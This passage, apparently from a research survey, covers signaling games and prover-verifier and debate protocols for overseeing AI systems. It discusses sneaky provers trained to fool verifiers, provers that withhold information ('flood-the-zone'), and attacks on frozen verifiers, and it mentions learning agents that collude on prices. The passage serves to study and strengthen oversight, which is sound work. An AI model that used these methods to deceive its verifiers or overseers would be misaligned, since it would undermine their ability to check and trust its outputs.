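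### When one state is more common

The players can get stuck babbling if one state is more common. Suppose the passport arrives 80% of the time. The payoff now changes with r at the rate 0.8x − 0.2y and with t at the rate 0.8(1 − x) − 0.2(1 − y). If the sender says "go" half the time in both states, both rates are 0.3, so the traveler learns to book regardless of the message. The payoff changes with x at the rate 0.8R and with y at the rate −0.2R. As r and t approach 1, R approaches 0, so the sender loses its incentive to distinguish the states.

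Suppose the passport arrives 80% of the time. The sender starts by saying "go" with probability 51% when it will arrive and 49% when it won't, and the traveler books with probability 51% after "go" and 49% after "stay". If both learn at the same speed, the traveler ends up always booking, and the sender ends up saying "go" 59% of the time when the passport will arrive and 47% when it won't. The words still carry a little information, but the passport arrives 76% of the time even after "stay", so the traveler is right to book. Each player earns 0.8, compared with 1 under the plain code. They would reach the plain code if the two states were equally likely, or if they started at 55% and 45% instead.

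If the traveler explores by ignoring the word and choosing at random, this doesn't help the pair escape, because it changes r and t equally and leaves R at 0. The sender could escape by chance, because x and y are free to drift while the traveler ignores the word. But with y at 47%, x would have to drift above 87% before the traveler had a reason to stay home after "stay".

The same happens in populations where strategies that earn more spread. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms considers a babbling population joined by a few receivers who distinguish between the signals. These newcomers do as well as everyone else when the states are equally likely, so they can become established. When one state is more common, they do much worse than receivers who always choose the action suited to it. Evolution then sometimes reaches a signaling system and sometimes a pooling equilibrium,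 and pooling is more likely the more the states' probabilities differ.

A judge that reports a probability instead of yes or no avoids this trap. With the sender described above, the judge's best estimate of the probability of the more common state is about 83% after "go" and 76% after "stay". If both players lose the square of the judge's error, the sender gains by widening the gap between these estimates, and the judge then responds more strongly to the messages. Babbling is therefore unstable again, even though one state is four times as common as the other.

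### A prover who always wants acceptance

When the prover always wants acceptance, a good starting point isn't enough either. Suppose 30% of answers are right, and let "go" now mean "my answer is right". The prover sends "go" with probability x when its answer is right and y when it is wrong. The judge accepts with probability r after "go" and t without it. The derivative of the judge's accuracy with respect to r is 0.3x − 0.7y. The derivative of the prover's acceptance rate is 0.3R with respect to x and 0.7R with respect to y, where R = r − t.

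Both of the prover's rates have the same sign as R, so whatever message gets right answers accepted also becomes more common with wrong answers. If the pair starts with perfect honesty and perfect trust (x and r are 1, y and t are 0), provers with wrong answers start to claim that they are right. The judge keeps trusting claims until y passes 3/7, when fewer than half of them are true. If both players learn at the same speed, the judge still accepts 82% of claims by the time every prover with a wrong answer lies. It then learns to reject everything, and its accuracy settles at 70%.

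A judge that learns faster only shortens the period of deception. If it learns 100 times as fast as the prover, it rejects every claim by the time 53% of provers with wrong answers lie, and its accuracy again settles at 70%. To separate x from y, the designer has to make false claims less rewarding than true ones, for example through checks or evidence. The order in which the players commit can also change where gradient methods converge.

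### Evolution and learning by reinforcement

A more general test of which codes survive is evolutionary stability, which means that a small group with a different strategy can't invade the population. In 1993, Karl Wärneryd studied cheap-talk games in which the players have identical interests and use only deterministic strategies. He proved that every equilibrium that meets a weak condition of evolutionary stability is fully informative, according to *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026). Andreas Blume, Yong-Gwan Kim and Joel Sobel reached a similar conclusion for common-interest games in the same year, using a condition on sets of strategies.

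Restricting players to deterministic strategies affects whether a population can escape babbling. Suppose everyone babbles and the passport arrives 80% of the time. If senders always say "go", a receiver who would stay home after "stay" never hears that word and loses nothing, so such receivers can accumulate by chance. Once there are enough of them, a sender who says "stay" when the passport doesn't arrive earns more than the other senders. But if senders pick either word at random, such a receiver is right only half the time and disappears. Christina Pawlowitsch showed in 2008 that populations with identical interests can get stuck at a suboptimal language when mixed strategies are possible. She used the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

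With three or more states, players can get stuck in what economists call partial pooling, even when all states are equally likely. Suppose Alaska, Bali and Crete are each the best destination a third of the time, and the sender has the words A, B and C. It says A when either Alaska or Bali is best, and picks B or C at random when Crete is best. The traveler chooses Alaska or Bali at random after A, and Crete after B or C. She is right two-thirds of the time. If Bali is best, the sender gains nothing by saying B, because the traveler would go to Crete. The traveler shouldn't change her response to B either, because she hears it only when Crete is best.

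*Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger, 2007) found that states of partial communication can evolve with positive probability under standard evolutionary dynamics. *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms, Smead and colleagues, 2010) compares signaling systems and partial pooling in finite and infinite populations, with and without mutation. It considers only games with pure common interest, so conflict between the players can't explain a failure to communicate.

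Individual learners can get stuck in the same way. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal* (2009), study players who choose by drawing colored balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, with a color for each word, and the receiver has one urn for each word, with a color for each action. Both players return the balls they drew, and after a success each adds another ball of the same color. If each urn starts with one ball of each color, the first success raises the probability of repeating a choice from 1/2 to 2/3, but later successes change it less and less, so early luck strongly influences which code the players learn. With two equally likely states, Argiento and colleagues prove that the players always approach perfect coordination in the long run.

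*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) extends the analysis to any number of equally likely states and signals of any number. It proves that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but not always to its maximum. A code can have synonyms, where several signals stand for one state, and bottlenecks, where one signal stands for several states. The urn process can end at any code that uses every signal and state and in which no link between a signal and a state belongs to both a synonym and a bottleneck. The three-destination code meets this condition. One example in the paper earns 80% of the maximum payoff.

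*Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* reports that uneven state probabilities make pooling more likely in such learning. Negative reinforcement, which makes a choice less likely after a failure, and some kinds of random mutation make pooling less likely. Noise can help because it moves players away from a code when small changes to it would gain them nothing.

Costly signaling can make honesty an equilibrium when interests conflict, but learning may seldom reach that equilibrium. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* simulates the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which an animal can signal its need at a cost and a relative decides whether to give up a resource. The researchers drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest, costly signaling was an equilibrium, and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of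 the versions, the honest equilibrium had an extremely small basin of attraction. A penalty for lying may therefore be of little use, even if it makes honesty an equilibrium, when training starts far from that equilibrium.

### A learning sender and a receiver who keeps up

Calvano and colleagues give the most detailed theory of a reinforcement learner in the Crawford–Sobel game. In their version, the quality θ takes one of K evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the sender has K messages. The payoffs are the same as before, and b is the sender's bias.

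The sender uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(θ, m) of the payoff from sending message m at quality θ. After earning a payoff u, it updates only the entry that it used:

Q(θ, m) ← (1 − α) Q(θ, m) + αu

Here α is the learning rate. The sender chooses messages with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly it favors messages with high estimates. A small share ε of the time, it instead picks a message uniformly at random. The receiver knows the sender's current probabilities and always gives the best score, which is the average quality given the message it received.

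When b is 0, learning moves the players away from babbling. Suppose the sender happens to use one message slightly more often when quality is 0.2. The receiver's score for that message moves from 0.5 toward 0.2, so the message becomes more rewarding at 0.2 and less rewarding at 0.9. The sender then uses it more at 0.2 and less at 0.9, which moves the receiver's score further toward 0.2.

Calvano and colleagues prove that when T and ε end up small enough, every code this sender can settle on gives each message an unbroken range of qualities, gives the middle quality its own messages, and has neighboring groups that differ in size by at most one. With 21 qualities, the least informative code of this kind puts the middle quality alone and divides the ten on each side into groups of one, two, three and four. On the researchers' scale, where babbling scores 0 and full revelation scores 1, this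 code scores 0.98, so a sender that settles gives at least 98% of the possible benefit. This minimum approaches 100% as K grows.

They ran the simulation 1,000 times from each of two starting points, and every run settled.

| Sender's initial strategy | Lowest score | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Full revelation | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

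The initial strategy mattered, but even a sender that started out fully revealing its quality lost some precision. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration. When the sender sometimes picks messages at random, the receiver can't be sure what a message means, so it gives scores closer to 0.5. A sender with quality 0.1 then does better by using the message for an even lower quality. Near each end of the scale, this exaggeration leads senders with different qualities to use the same message. When the researchers very slowly lowered the temperature to a very small value, the sender nearly always learned to reveal its quality fully.

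The 98% guarantee depends on the receiver giving graded scores, because such a receiver responds to even slightly informative messages. In the three-destination game, where only the exact choice earns anything, players can settle on a code that earns two-thirds of the maximum payoff.

### Biased senders and the languages they learn

None of the Crawford–Sobel equilibria is stable under this learning rule when the bias is more than half the distance between neighboring qualities. Suppose the bias b is 0.1 and the players are in the equilibrium with scores of 0.15 and 0.65. The sender occasionally sends an otherwise unused message at random. The receiver learns nothing about quality from that message, so it gives a score of 0.5. A sender with quality 0.4 most wants a score of 0.5, so it learns to use the message instead of the one that gets 0.65. The sender could settle only near an equilibrium,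 and Calvano and colleagues prove that it can't settle near any of them, so its language must keep changing.

In the simulations, the highest qualities shared stable messages, but below a cutoff the sender's use of messages kept cycling. For each quality below the cutoff, the sender learned to copy the message of a higher quality. Eventually it used the message for the lowest quality only when exploring at random, so the receiver began to answer that message with a score near 0.5. The sender then started using the message for middling qualities, and the cycle continued. Because the receiver kept up with these changes, it could infer the qualities below the cutoff almost exactly. Both players earned more on average than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

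Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulate a similar game in which the receiver also learns by reinforcement. They ran 1,000 simulations at each level of bias, with 6 qualities, 6 messages and 11 possible scores. The players usually settled at or very near a Nash equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the most informative equilibrium or the next best one. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium. Below 0.1, communication became coarser at smaller biases than theory requires. Learning therefore doesn't always reach the most informative equilibrium, which NITS would select.

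The two studies may differ because their receivers treat unused messages differently. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the receiver learns responses to redundant messages that give the sender no reason to use them. If the sender keeps exploring and the receiver always gives its best reply, the receiver has to answer such messages with a score near 0.5, which upsets the equilibrium. The persistent exploration in Calvano and colleagues' model could therefore explain much of the cycling, but neither study isolates its effect.

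Condorelli and Furlan also found that more exploration made the players more likely to reach an equilibrium and brought them closer to the best one. Their fastest schedule took about 200,000 interactions and their slowest about 3.2 million. But Calvano and colleagues found that with a biased sender who cycles, reducing the randomness of the sender's choices more slowly eventually lowered the sender's payoff. A developer who doesn't know whether the prover and judge share interests therefore can't assume that longer exploration will help.

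The theorems in *The Algorithmic Advantage* still hold if the receiver doesn't know the sender's strategy at first and has to learn the right scores, as long as it eventually learns much faster than the sender. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver that learns more slowly would get less information, because the sender would be responding to outdated scores and might overcorrect. The cycles might then collapse into babbling.

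Condorelli and Furlan found that when low qualities were more common than high ones, learning left the receiver worse off than babbling would. The receiver's average payoff was lower than it could have earned by always giving the same score, while the sender did better than under babbling. An overseer in this position would make better decisions if it ignored the advice. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect the cause is that the receiver sometimes has several equally good scores to choose from.

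### Finding an equilibrium and keeping it

A learning rule may be able to stay at an equilibrium it would never have reached on its own. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) report evidence of this from simulated two-seller markets in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. They looked for collusive outcomes, in which profits were well above the competitive level, the two sellers earned similar amounts, and a seller responded to its rival's price cut by cutting its own price and later raising it again.

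The researchers tested policy gradient, which makes a choice more likely after it earns a high reward. In a small model without a language model, it reached none of the desired outcomes in 265 tests across 18 conditions, even when given all the relevant information about past prices. Q-learning found such outcomes in the same model. They then placed an agent that used only policy gradient in a collusive equilibrium. The agent stayed there in all 80 tests when its choices were nearly deterministic, but left the equilibrium with all five random seeds when its choices were more random.

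Arslan and colleagues tested whether a language model with 0.5 billion parameters could maintain the collusive equilibrium when playing against itself, but training destroyed the equilibrium within 250 rounds. They tested only two random seeds, so this is weak evidence about language models in general. Collusive prices also depend on players responding to past behavior, which a single signaling game doesn't require.

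Signaling games show one way that randomness can destroy a good equilibrium. Suppose again that the passport arrives 80% of the time, and the players already use the plain code, but random choice makes the sender say the wrong word with probability h in both states. After "stay", the traveler should book anyway if

0.8h > 0.2(1 − h)

which holds when h is above 20%. If the passport arrives 95% of the time, errors above 5% are enough. The code therefore becomes more fragile as one state becomes more common.

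This affects how a developer should train a prover and judge that share interests. Supervised training on honest examples can give them a code that they wouldn't have found by exploring. But if the prover is right 95% of the time, the judge has a reason to reject answers only if the messages have an error rate below 5%. Sampling the prover's messages at a high temperature could push the error rate above that level. The judge would then learn to accept everything, and the prover would lose its incentive to restore the code.

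### From tables to language models

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that learning with a table may not represent other systems well. Their sender had 21 qualities and 21 messages, so its table had only 441 entries. In the simulations with shared interests, it played 100 million rounds, or about 227,000 per entry on average. A language model can write so many different arguments that it will never try most of them, so a theorem that requires the sender to keep trying every message in every state can't guarantee what it learns.

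With a table, the sender can also change its behavior in one state without affecting the others, while a neural network uses the same weights for every state. Suppose, in the passport game with equally likely states, a fraction c of every change to x also carries over to y, and vice versa. S then grows at the rate (1 − c)R instead of R. If the traveler's two responses share changes to the same degree, the pair leaves babbling at 1 − c times the original speed. When c is 0.9, leaving babbling takes ten times as long. A developer who stops training early might then find the pair still babbling, although in theory it would eventually communicate.

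Training also usually adjusts a network's logits, which are then converted into probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves. For a choice between two messages, the gradient with respect to the logit equals the gradient with respect to x, the probability of one message, multiplied by x(1 − x). That factor is 0.25 when x is 50% but about 0.001 when x is 0.1%. A prover that almost never writes a certain argument therefore learns very slowly to use it, even if the judge would respond well. A judge that almost never accepts an argument is equally slow to start accepting it.

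Language models start with ordinary meanings, so S₀ and R₀ are positive, and a prover and judge with shared interests don't need to rely on luck. Calvano and colleagues also tried adding either a small payoff penalty for departing from a natural vocabulary or some receivers who take messages literally. In both cases, the sender learned to use the natural vocabulary. A penalty for moving away from the starting model could have a similar effect. But a prover that always wants acceptance still has an incentive to lie, even with ordinary meanings and this penalty.

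The assumption that the receiver keeps up is harder to satisfy. In the theory, the receiver either knows how often the sender uses each message in each state or learns this much faster than the sender changes. A judge model sees only samples of the prover's arguments, and the developer can tell it which answers were right only on questions that someone can grade. If a biased prover's language keeps changing, the judge could fall behind on questions that no one can grade. The final prover would also use whatever version of the language it had reached when training stopped, and a judge from an earlier checkpoint might misread it.

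## Letting the overseer commit first

In the learning models so far, neither player commits to a strategy in advance. A developer can change that by deciding which player chooses first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that serves it best, anticipating that the other, the follower, will give its own best reply. Anil and colleagues worked out how the order of moves changes the equilibria of their prover-verifier game.

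### Eight orders of play

The verifier assigns a probability p to each possible answer. Its loss is the average of −log p(correct answer), and the prover's loss is the average of −log p(yes), whether or not "yes" is correct.

The prover and verifier can choose their strategies at the same time, or either can go first. The question can appear before, between or after their choices, which makes eight orders. For each order, Anil and colleagues ask whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound. The last column of the table shows whether gradient descent finds a good protocol in a small test game.

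| Order of choices | Every good protocol is an equilibrium | Every equilibrium is a good protocol | What goes wrong | Gradient descent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players together, then question | Yes | No | Verifier ignores prover | Yes |
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Yes, if it starts nearby |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Yes, if it starts nearby |
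| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Prover withholds information | No |
| Question, then both players together | No | No | Verifier memorizes the answer | No |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Verifier memorizes the answer | No |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Verifier memorizes the answer | No |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Verifier memorizes the answer | No |

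In the last four rows, the verifier already knows the question and its answer when it chooses a strategy. If the answer is yes, the verifier can get zero loss by always saying yes, without reading any messages. In practice, a large verifier that trains repeatedly on a small set of questions could do something similar by memorizing their answers.

In the first row, the verifier has to choose one strategy for all questions, so it can't memorize a single answer, but babbling is still an equilibrium.

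### Why a prover that leads says nothing

When the prover commits first, it has a reason to hide what it knows. Suppose half the correct answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best reply is to give "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time. The prover's loss is then

−ln 0.5 = 0.693

Suppose instead that the messages are informative and leave the verifier at 0.9 half the time and at 0.1 the other half. The prover's average loss rises to

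−½ (ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) = 1.204

The prover loses less when the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, but this doesn't make up for the large loss when that probability is 0.1. If the messages revealed every answer, the verifier would give "yes" a probability of 0 on half the questions, and the prover's loss would be infinite.

Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true. It depends on the shape of the loss function. A well-calibrated verifier's probability of "yes" averages 0.5 however informative the messages are, so if the prover's reward were this probability, it would have no reason to prefer hiding information or revealing it. If the reward were the square of the probability, the prover would average 0.25 by revealing nothing, 0.41 in the 0.9-or-0.1 case and 0.5 by revealing everything.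 Using the logarithm instead favors hiding information, because the logarithm penalizes very low probabilities so heavily.

### Why a verifier that leads gets proofs

When the verifier commits first and the question appears later, the same losses lead to a good protocol. Suppose a complete and sound verification strategy exists and the verifier commits to it. The prover then sends a convincing proof whenever the correct answer is yes, and nothing it sends can make the verifier answer yes when the correct answer is no. The verifier is always right, so its loss is zero.

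Any other verifier has a positive loss. If it is incomplete, the correct answer to some question is yes but no message fully convinces the verifier. If it is unsound, the correct answer to some question is no but some message might get a yes, and the prover will find it. A verifier that anticipates this will be complete and sound, so every equilibrium with the verifier leading is a good protocol.

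The argument also removes babbling, because a leader compares strategies by what happens after the prover has adapted to them.

The proof assumes that the verifier is capable of a perfect protocol, that the prover can find the most convincing message for every question, and that the verifier finds the best strategy available to it. A strategy that is merely better than similar ones may still be unsound. A perfect verifier can also leave the prover with no reason to send proofs when the answer is yes. It gives "yes" a probability of 0 whenever the answer is no, so a prover that chooses one strategy for all questions has an infinite average loss whatever it does. Keeping the verifier's probabilities slightly above 0, as Anil and colleagues do in training, avoids this problem.

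### The erasure channel

To study learning, Anil and colleagues use a game based on the binary erasure channel, a model of a communication line that sometimes loses a bit. The prover sees a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and wants the verifier to answer 1. It can send the true bit or one of several blank messages, but never the wrong bit. Sending "1" therefore proves that the bit is 1, and the prover has no reason to send "0" because that would prove the bit is 0.

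Suppose the prover proves half of the 1s and sends a blank otherwise. After a blank, the verifier should give 1 a probability of 1/3. If the prover treats this probability as fixed, sending a proof instead of a blank for a 1 reduces its loss on that question from ln 3, about 1.10, to 0. The prover therefore proves more of the 1s. The verifier then gives 1 a lower probability after a blank, so each additional proof reduces the prover's loss by more. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent continues until the prover proves every 1, provided that every permitted message starts with a positive probability and the learning rates are reasonable.

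The verifier's best reply is the same whether or not the prover leads, but a prover that leads also takes into account that each proof makes blanks less convincing. Its average loss is 0.693 if it proves none of the 1s, 0.824 if it proves half and 1.319 if it proves 90%. Anil and colleagues show that gradient descent on this loss ends with the prover sending only blanks.

Because the rules of this game prevent false proofs, the positive result shows that the players can learn to use evidence that already exists, not that training can produce a standard of proof where none existed.

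### Testing a frozen verifier

A verifier can reach high accuracy during training without checking proofs if it relies on a "tell", such as a phrase that the current prover happens to use only when the answer is no. Anil and colleagues test for this by freezing the verifier and giving the prover more resources. In one version, they keep training the prover against the frozen verifier. In the other, they replace the prover with a strong optimizer that adjusts the message directly to make the verifier as likely as possible to output yes.

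They used both attacks on two tasks. In the erasure-channel task, small neural networks had 16 possible messages. In FindThePlus, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue pixels containing one 3 × 3 plus in either color, and the prover argued that the plus was blue. The verifier saw only parts of the image and relied on the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, to decide where to look.

For comparison, they trained verifiers with fully cooperative provers, which always argued for the correct answer. Under attack, these verifiers accepted every false claim on both tasks. The verifiers from the adversarial game rejected all false claims in three of the four tests and 99% in the fourth, in which the optimizer adjusted the messages for FindThePlus directly. All the verifiers accepted every true claim when the prover or optimizer tried to convince them. The paper's captions label the scores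 for false claims specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, which fits the numbers. The tables label the same scores "precision", but the cooperative verifiers score 0, and a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of 0.

The FindThePlus scores are the best of four runs, taken at the best point in training, because the verifier's performance kept fluctuating. Anil and colleagues also trained the prover to recognize the plus's color before the game began. This gave its first messages some connection to the truth, so the verifier was less likely to learn to ignore them. The experiment shows that training can reach a robust protocol, but not how often it does so without help.

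### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models that solve grade-school math problems. The prover writes a full solution, and the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. The same model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with a correct solution in the helpful role and a wrong one in the sneaky role.

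Training alternates between the verifier and the prover over several rounds. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from all the provers so far. The researchers then freeze it and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning. In the next round, both models start again from their original weights, and only the verifier's training data changes.

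Kirchner and colleagues prove a version of the verifier-leading theorem for this game. They assume that the prover can give any solution to any problem. They also assume that a solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards.

The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first rule. It gives −1 to any solution that the verifier scores below the average for that problem, even if the solution fits the role. A reward closer to the theorem gave role-fitting solutions the verifier's score and all others a fixed penalty, but the verifiers trained with it did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of checking the math. Under this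 reward, a very small classifier could tell the two provers apart throughout training. Under the reward that worked better, it could do so in early rounds but was close to guessing by the last.

To test the verifiers, the researchers froze them and trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. The new provers generally needed more training steps to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

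The theorem's assumption about the verifier's ability may explain the results with verifiers of other sizes. With a verifier 1/10,000 the size of the prover, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this weak may be unable to check the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover also did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because a sneaky prover of the same size can predict its mistakes more easily. The researchers did not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

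They also tested whether people could check the solutions, collecting 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors who had 45 seconds per solution. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and the contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. After the prover-verifier game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved more problems. The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. In a pilot, ten contractors became worse at spotting its errors over the rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or learning could have affected their judgments.

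The game also made the prover less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports 60% accuracy with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax, because the model solves fewer problems in exchange for solutions that others can check.

### Solving first and explaining afterward

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tries to avoid the tax by using separate models to solve the problem and to make the solution checkable. The researchers train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work so that the verifier can check it. A faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator has access to the correct answer and has to argue for a different one. The paper proves that in every equilibrium where the verifier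 commits first, the faithful translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

The experiment used Llama-2, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters, for the solver and translators, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters for the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 math problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
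| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less informative because the ordinary prover had to write a checkable solution immediately, while the translator could draw on a solution another model had already worked out. The paper acknowledges that letting the ordinary prover reason first might also have reduced the tax.

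The researchers didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one example suggests a problem. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. By the last round, the faithful translator writes that the numbers are 42 and 126, then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but answers 126. Because the arguments are the same, a reader has to do the addition to tell which answer is right. A verifier that can add may reward this brevity, although it leaves part of the work to the reader.

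### Proofs that are sometimes wrong

All of these theorems require a perfect verifier, which no language model is. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that the match between equilibria and good protocols no longer holds if the verifier may make mistakes. They call a protocol valid if its highest error rate on any question whose answer is yes, plus its highest error rate on any question whose answer is no, is below 1. A verifier that always says yes has error rates of 0 and 1, which add up to exactly 1, so it narrowly fails.

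In the counterexample, one verifier accepts every true claim and accepts false claims at most 5/8 of the time. The protocol is valid, but the verifier is not in equilibrium with a prover whose false claims it accepts only 3/8 of the time, because the prover can raise that rate to 5/8 on one question by sending a different message.

Hammond and Adam-Day also claim that an equilibrium of Anil and colleagues' game can be invalid, but their example isn't an equilibrium, because its prover could get the most common true claim accepted more often by changing one message. A simpler case supports the claim. Suppose a verifier can mix two rules whose error rates don't depend on what the prover sends. The first is always right on 98% of questions and always wrong on the rest. The second is wrong a third of the time on every question, so it is valid. To minimize its average log loss, the verifier should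 use the first rule 94% of the time. On the other 2% of questions, it then accepts false claims 96% of the time and true claims 4% of the time.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the average with the worst case. Their verifier minimizes the sum of its highest error rates on the two types of question. With this loss, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. They also let the verifier ask questions before deciding. A protocol with a single message and no false acceptances can cover only problems in NP, where a short proof can establish a "yes". A longer exchange covers PSPACE, which includes NP and which most computer scientists believe is much larger.

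The researchers tested several protocols on Python programs, half of which contained a small bug. GPT-4o played the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini the verifiers, and they fine-tuned both over eight rounds. Protocols that let the verifier question one or two provers improved its accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of this gain probably came from the training method, which kept only the exchanges that the verifier had judged correctly. The verifier trained alone already rejected most programs, and this selection made it reject even more. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the correct ones during training, its accuracy rose sharply, while accuracy under the other protocols changed little on average.

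### Does alternating training give the verifier the lead?

The theorems assume that the verifier anticipates the prover's reply, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to, because each update improves the verifier against messages it has already received. In the earlier equilibrium, 70% of answers are right, the prover shows no proofs and the verifier accepts everything. Even if every right answer has a proof, further training on answers without proofs only teaches the verifier to keep accepting them.

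A verifier that committed first would refuse any answer without a proof. At first it would reject everything and be right only 30% of the time. Once the prover adapted by showing its proofs, the verifier would always be right. Alternating training never takes this step, because the verifier's accuracy would have to fall from 70% to 30% before it could rise. A developer could set this rule by hand and keep the verifier fixed until the prover adapts. Kirchner and colleagues avoid this particular problem in another way, because half the solutions in their verifier's training data are wrong.

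According to Hammond and Adam-Day, a verifier leads when the prover learns much faster than it does and so stays close to its best reply. The verifier's update also needs a correction for how the prover's reply will change. Computing this correction exactly requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the prover, which is impractical for a large model. Hammond and Adam-Day don't use this method in their experiments.

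Anil and colleagues did nearly the opposite in the erasure-channel task, where they updated the verifier five times for every prover update. Their convergence proof also assumes that the verifier learns much faster. This doesn't give the prover the lead in the harmful sense, because its updates ignore how the verifier will react. In FindThePlus, they began with one prover update per verifier update and raised that to as many as 15 once the verifier was doing well. They describe their method as a search for Nash equilibria, and they can then test whether the verifier is also sound.

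Kirchner and colleagues come closer to letting the verifier commit first, since they freeze it while the prover trains. But the next verifier is trained on earlier attacks, not on the ones the next prover will find. If there were only 20 ways to fool a verifier and each round exposed a new one, a verifier trained to resist all past attacks would be safe after 20 rounds. Language allows far more than 20, so safety depends on whether resistance to known attacks carries over to new ones. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently.

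Some related methods weaken the opponent or let a player other than the overseer commit first. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* replaces the trained sneaky player with evidence corrupted by added noise. This takes less compute, but the noise isn't optimized to find the receiver's weaknesses. In the debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the answering debater commits first, because the proof constructs a strategy for the opponent that works only against a fixed debater.

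If the final verifier is complete and sound, a developer doesn't need to know whether it led during training. The frozen-verifier test checks the final verifier directly, but an attack that fails after 8,000 training steps doesn't rule out a false proof that a longer or different search would find. The test also requires questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a proof that convinced the verifier was false.

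## Debate rules that make honesty the best reply to any opponent

Letting the verifier commit first removes some bad equilibria, but only if training reproduces that order of moves. A designer can also change the rules on what debaters may do so that an honest debater wins however its opponent plays. Such rules would leave less for training to get right.

### Four guarantees

Theorems about debate offer guarantees of different strengths. The table lists them by how much they leave to training, starting with the most.

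| Guarantee | What training still has to do |
|---|---|
| An honest equilibrium exists | Reach that equilibrium and no other |
| Every equilibrium gives right answers | Reach any equilibrium |
| Every fixed lie has a winning reply | Find the reply to the current opponent, and a new one whenever the opponent changes |
| One honest strategy wins against every opponent | Find that strategy |

The third guarantee can be weaker than the second when debaters randomize. Suppose Alice has to defend a false answer. She hides the one false step of her argument in one of ten places, and Bob can check only one. If she always uses the same place, Bob wins every time once he learns this. If she picks the place at random, he wins at most 10% of the time. Every fixed lie therefore has a winning reply, but Alice still wins 90% of the debates in equilibrium. The fourth guarantee closes this gap by requiring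 the honest strategy to win even against lies that Alice picks at random.

### Cross-examination

In 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people in every role. They used physics questions that the debaters understood well but that confused most judges. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a worse one. The team wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

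Free-form debates did not make honesty the best reply, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and change the subject. Researchers then required debaters to split each argument into smaller claims and continue the debate on one of them, which exposed a new problem with ambiguous wording.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10. She supports this by claiming that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If Bob attacks the first supporting claim, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he attacks the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each defense is true under one reading of "between", but her total counts 5 twice.

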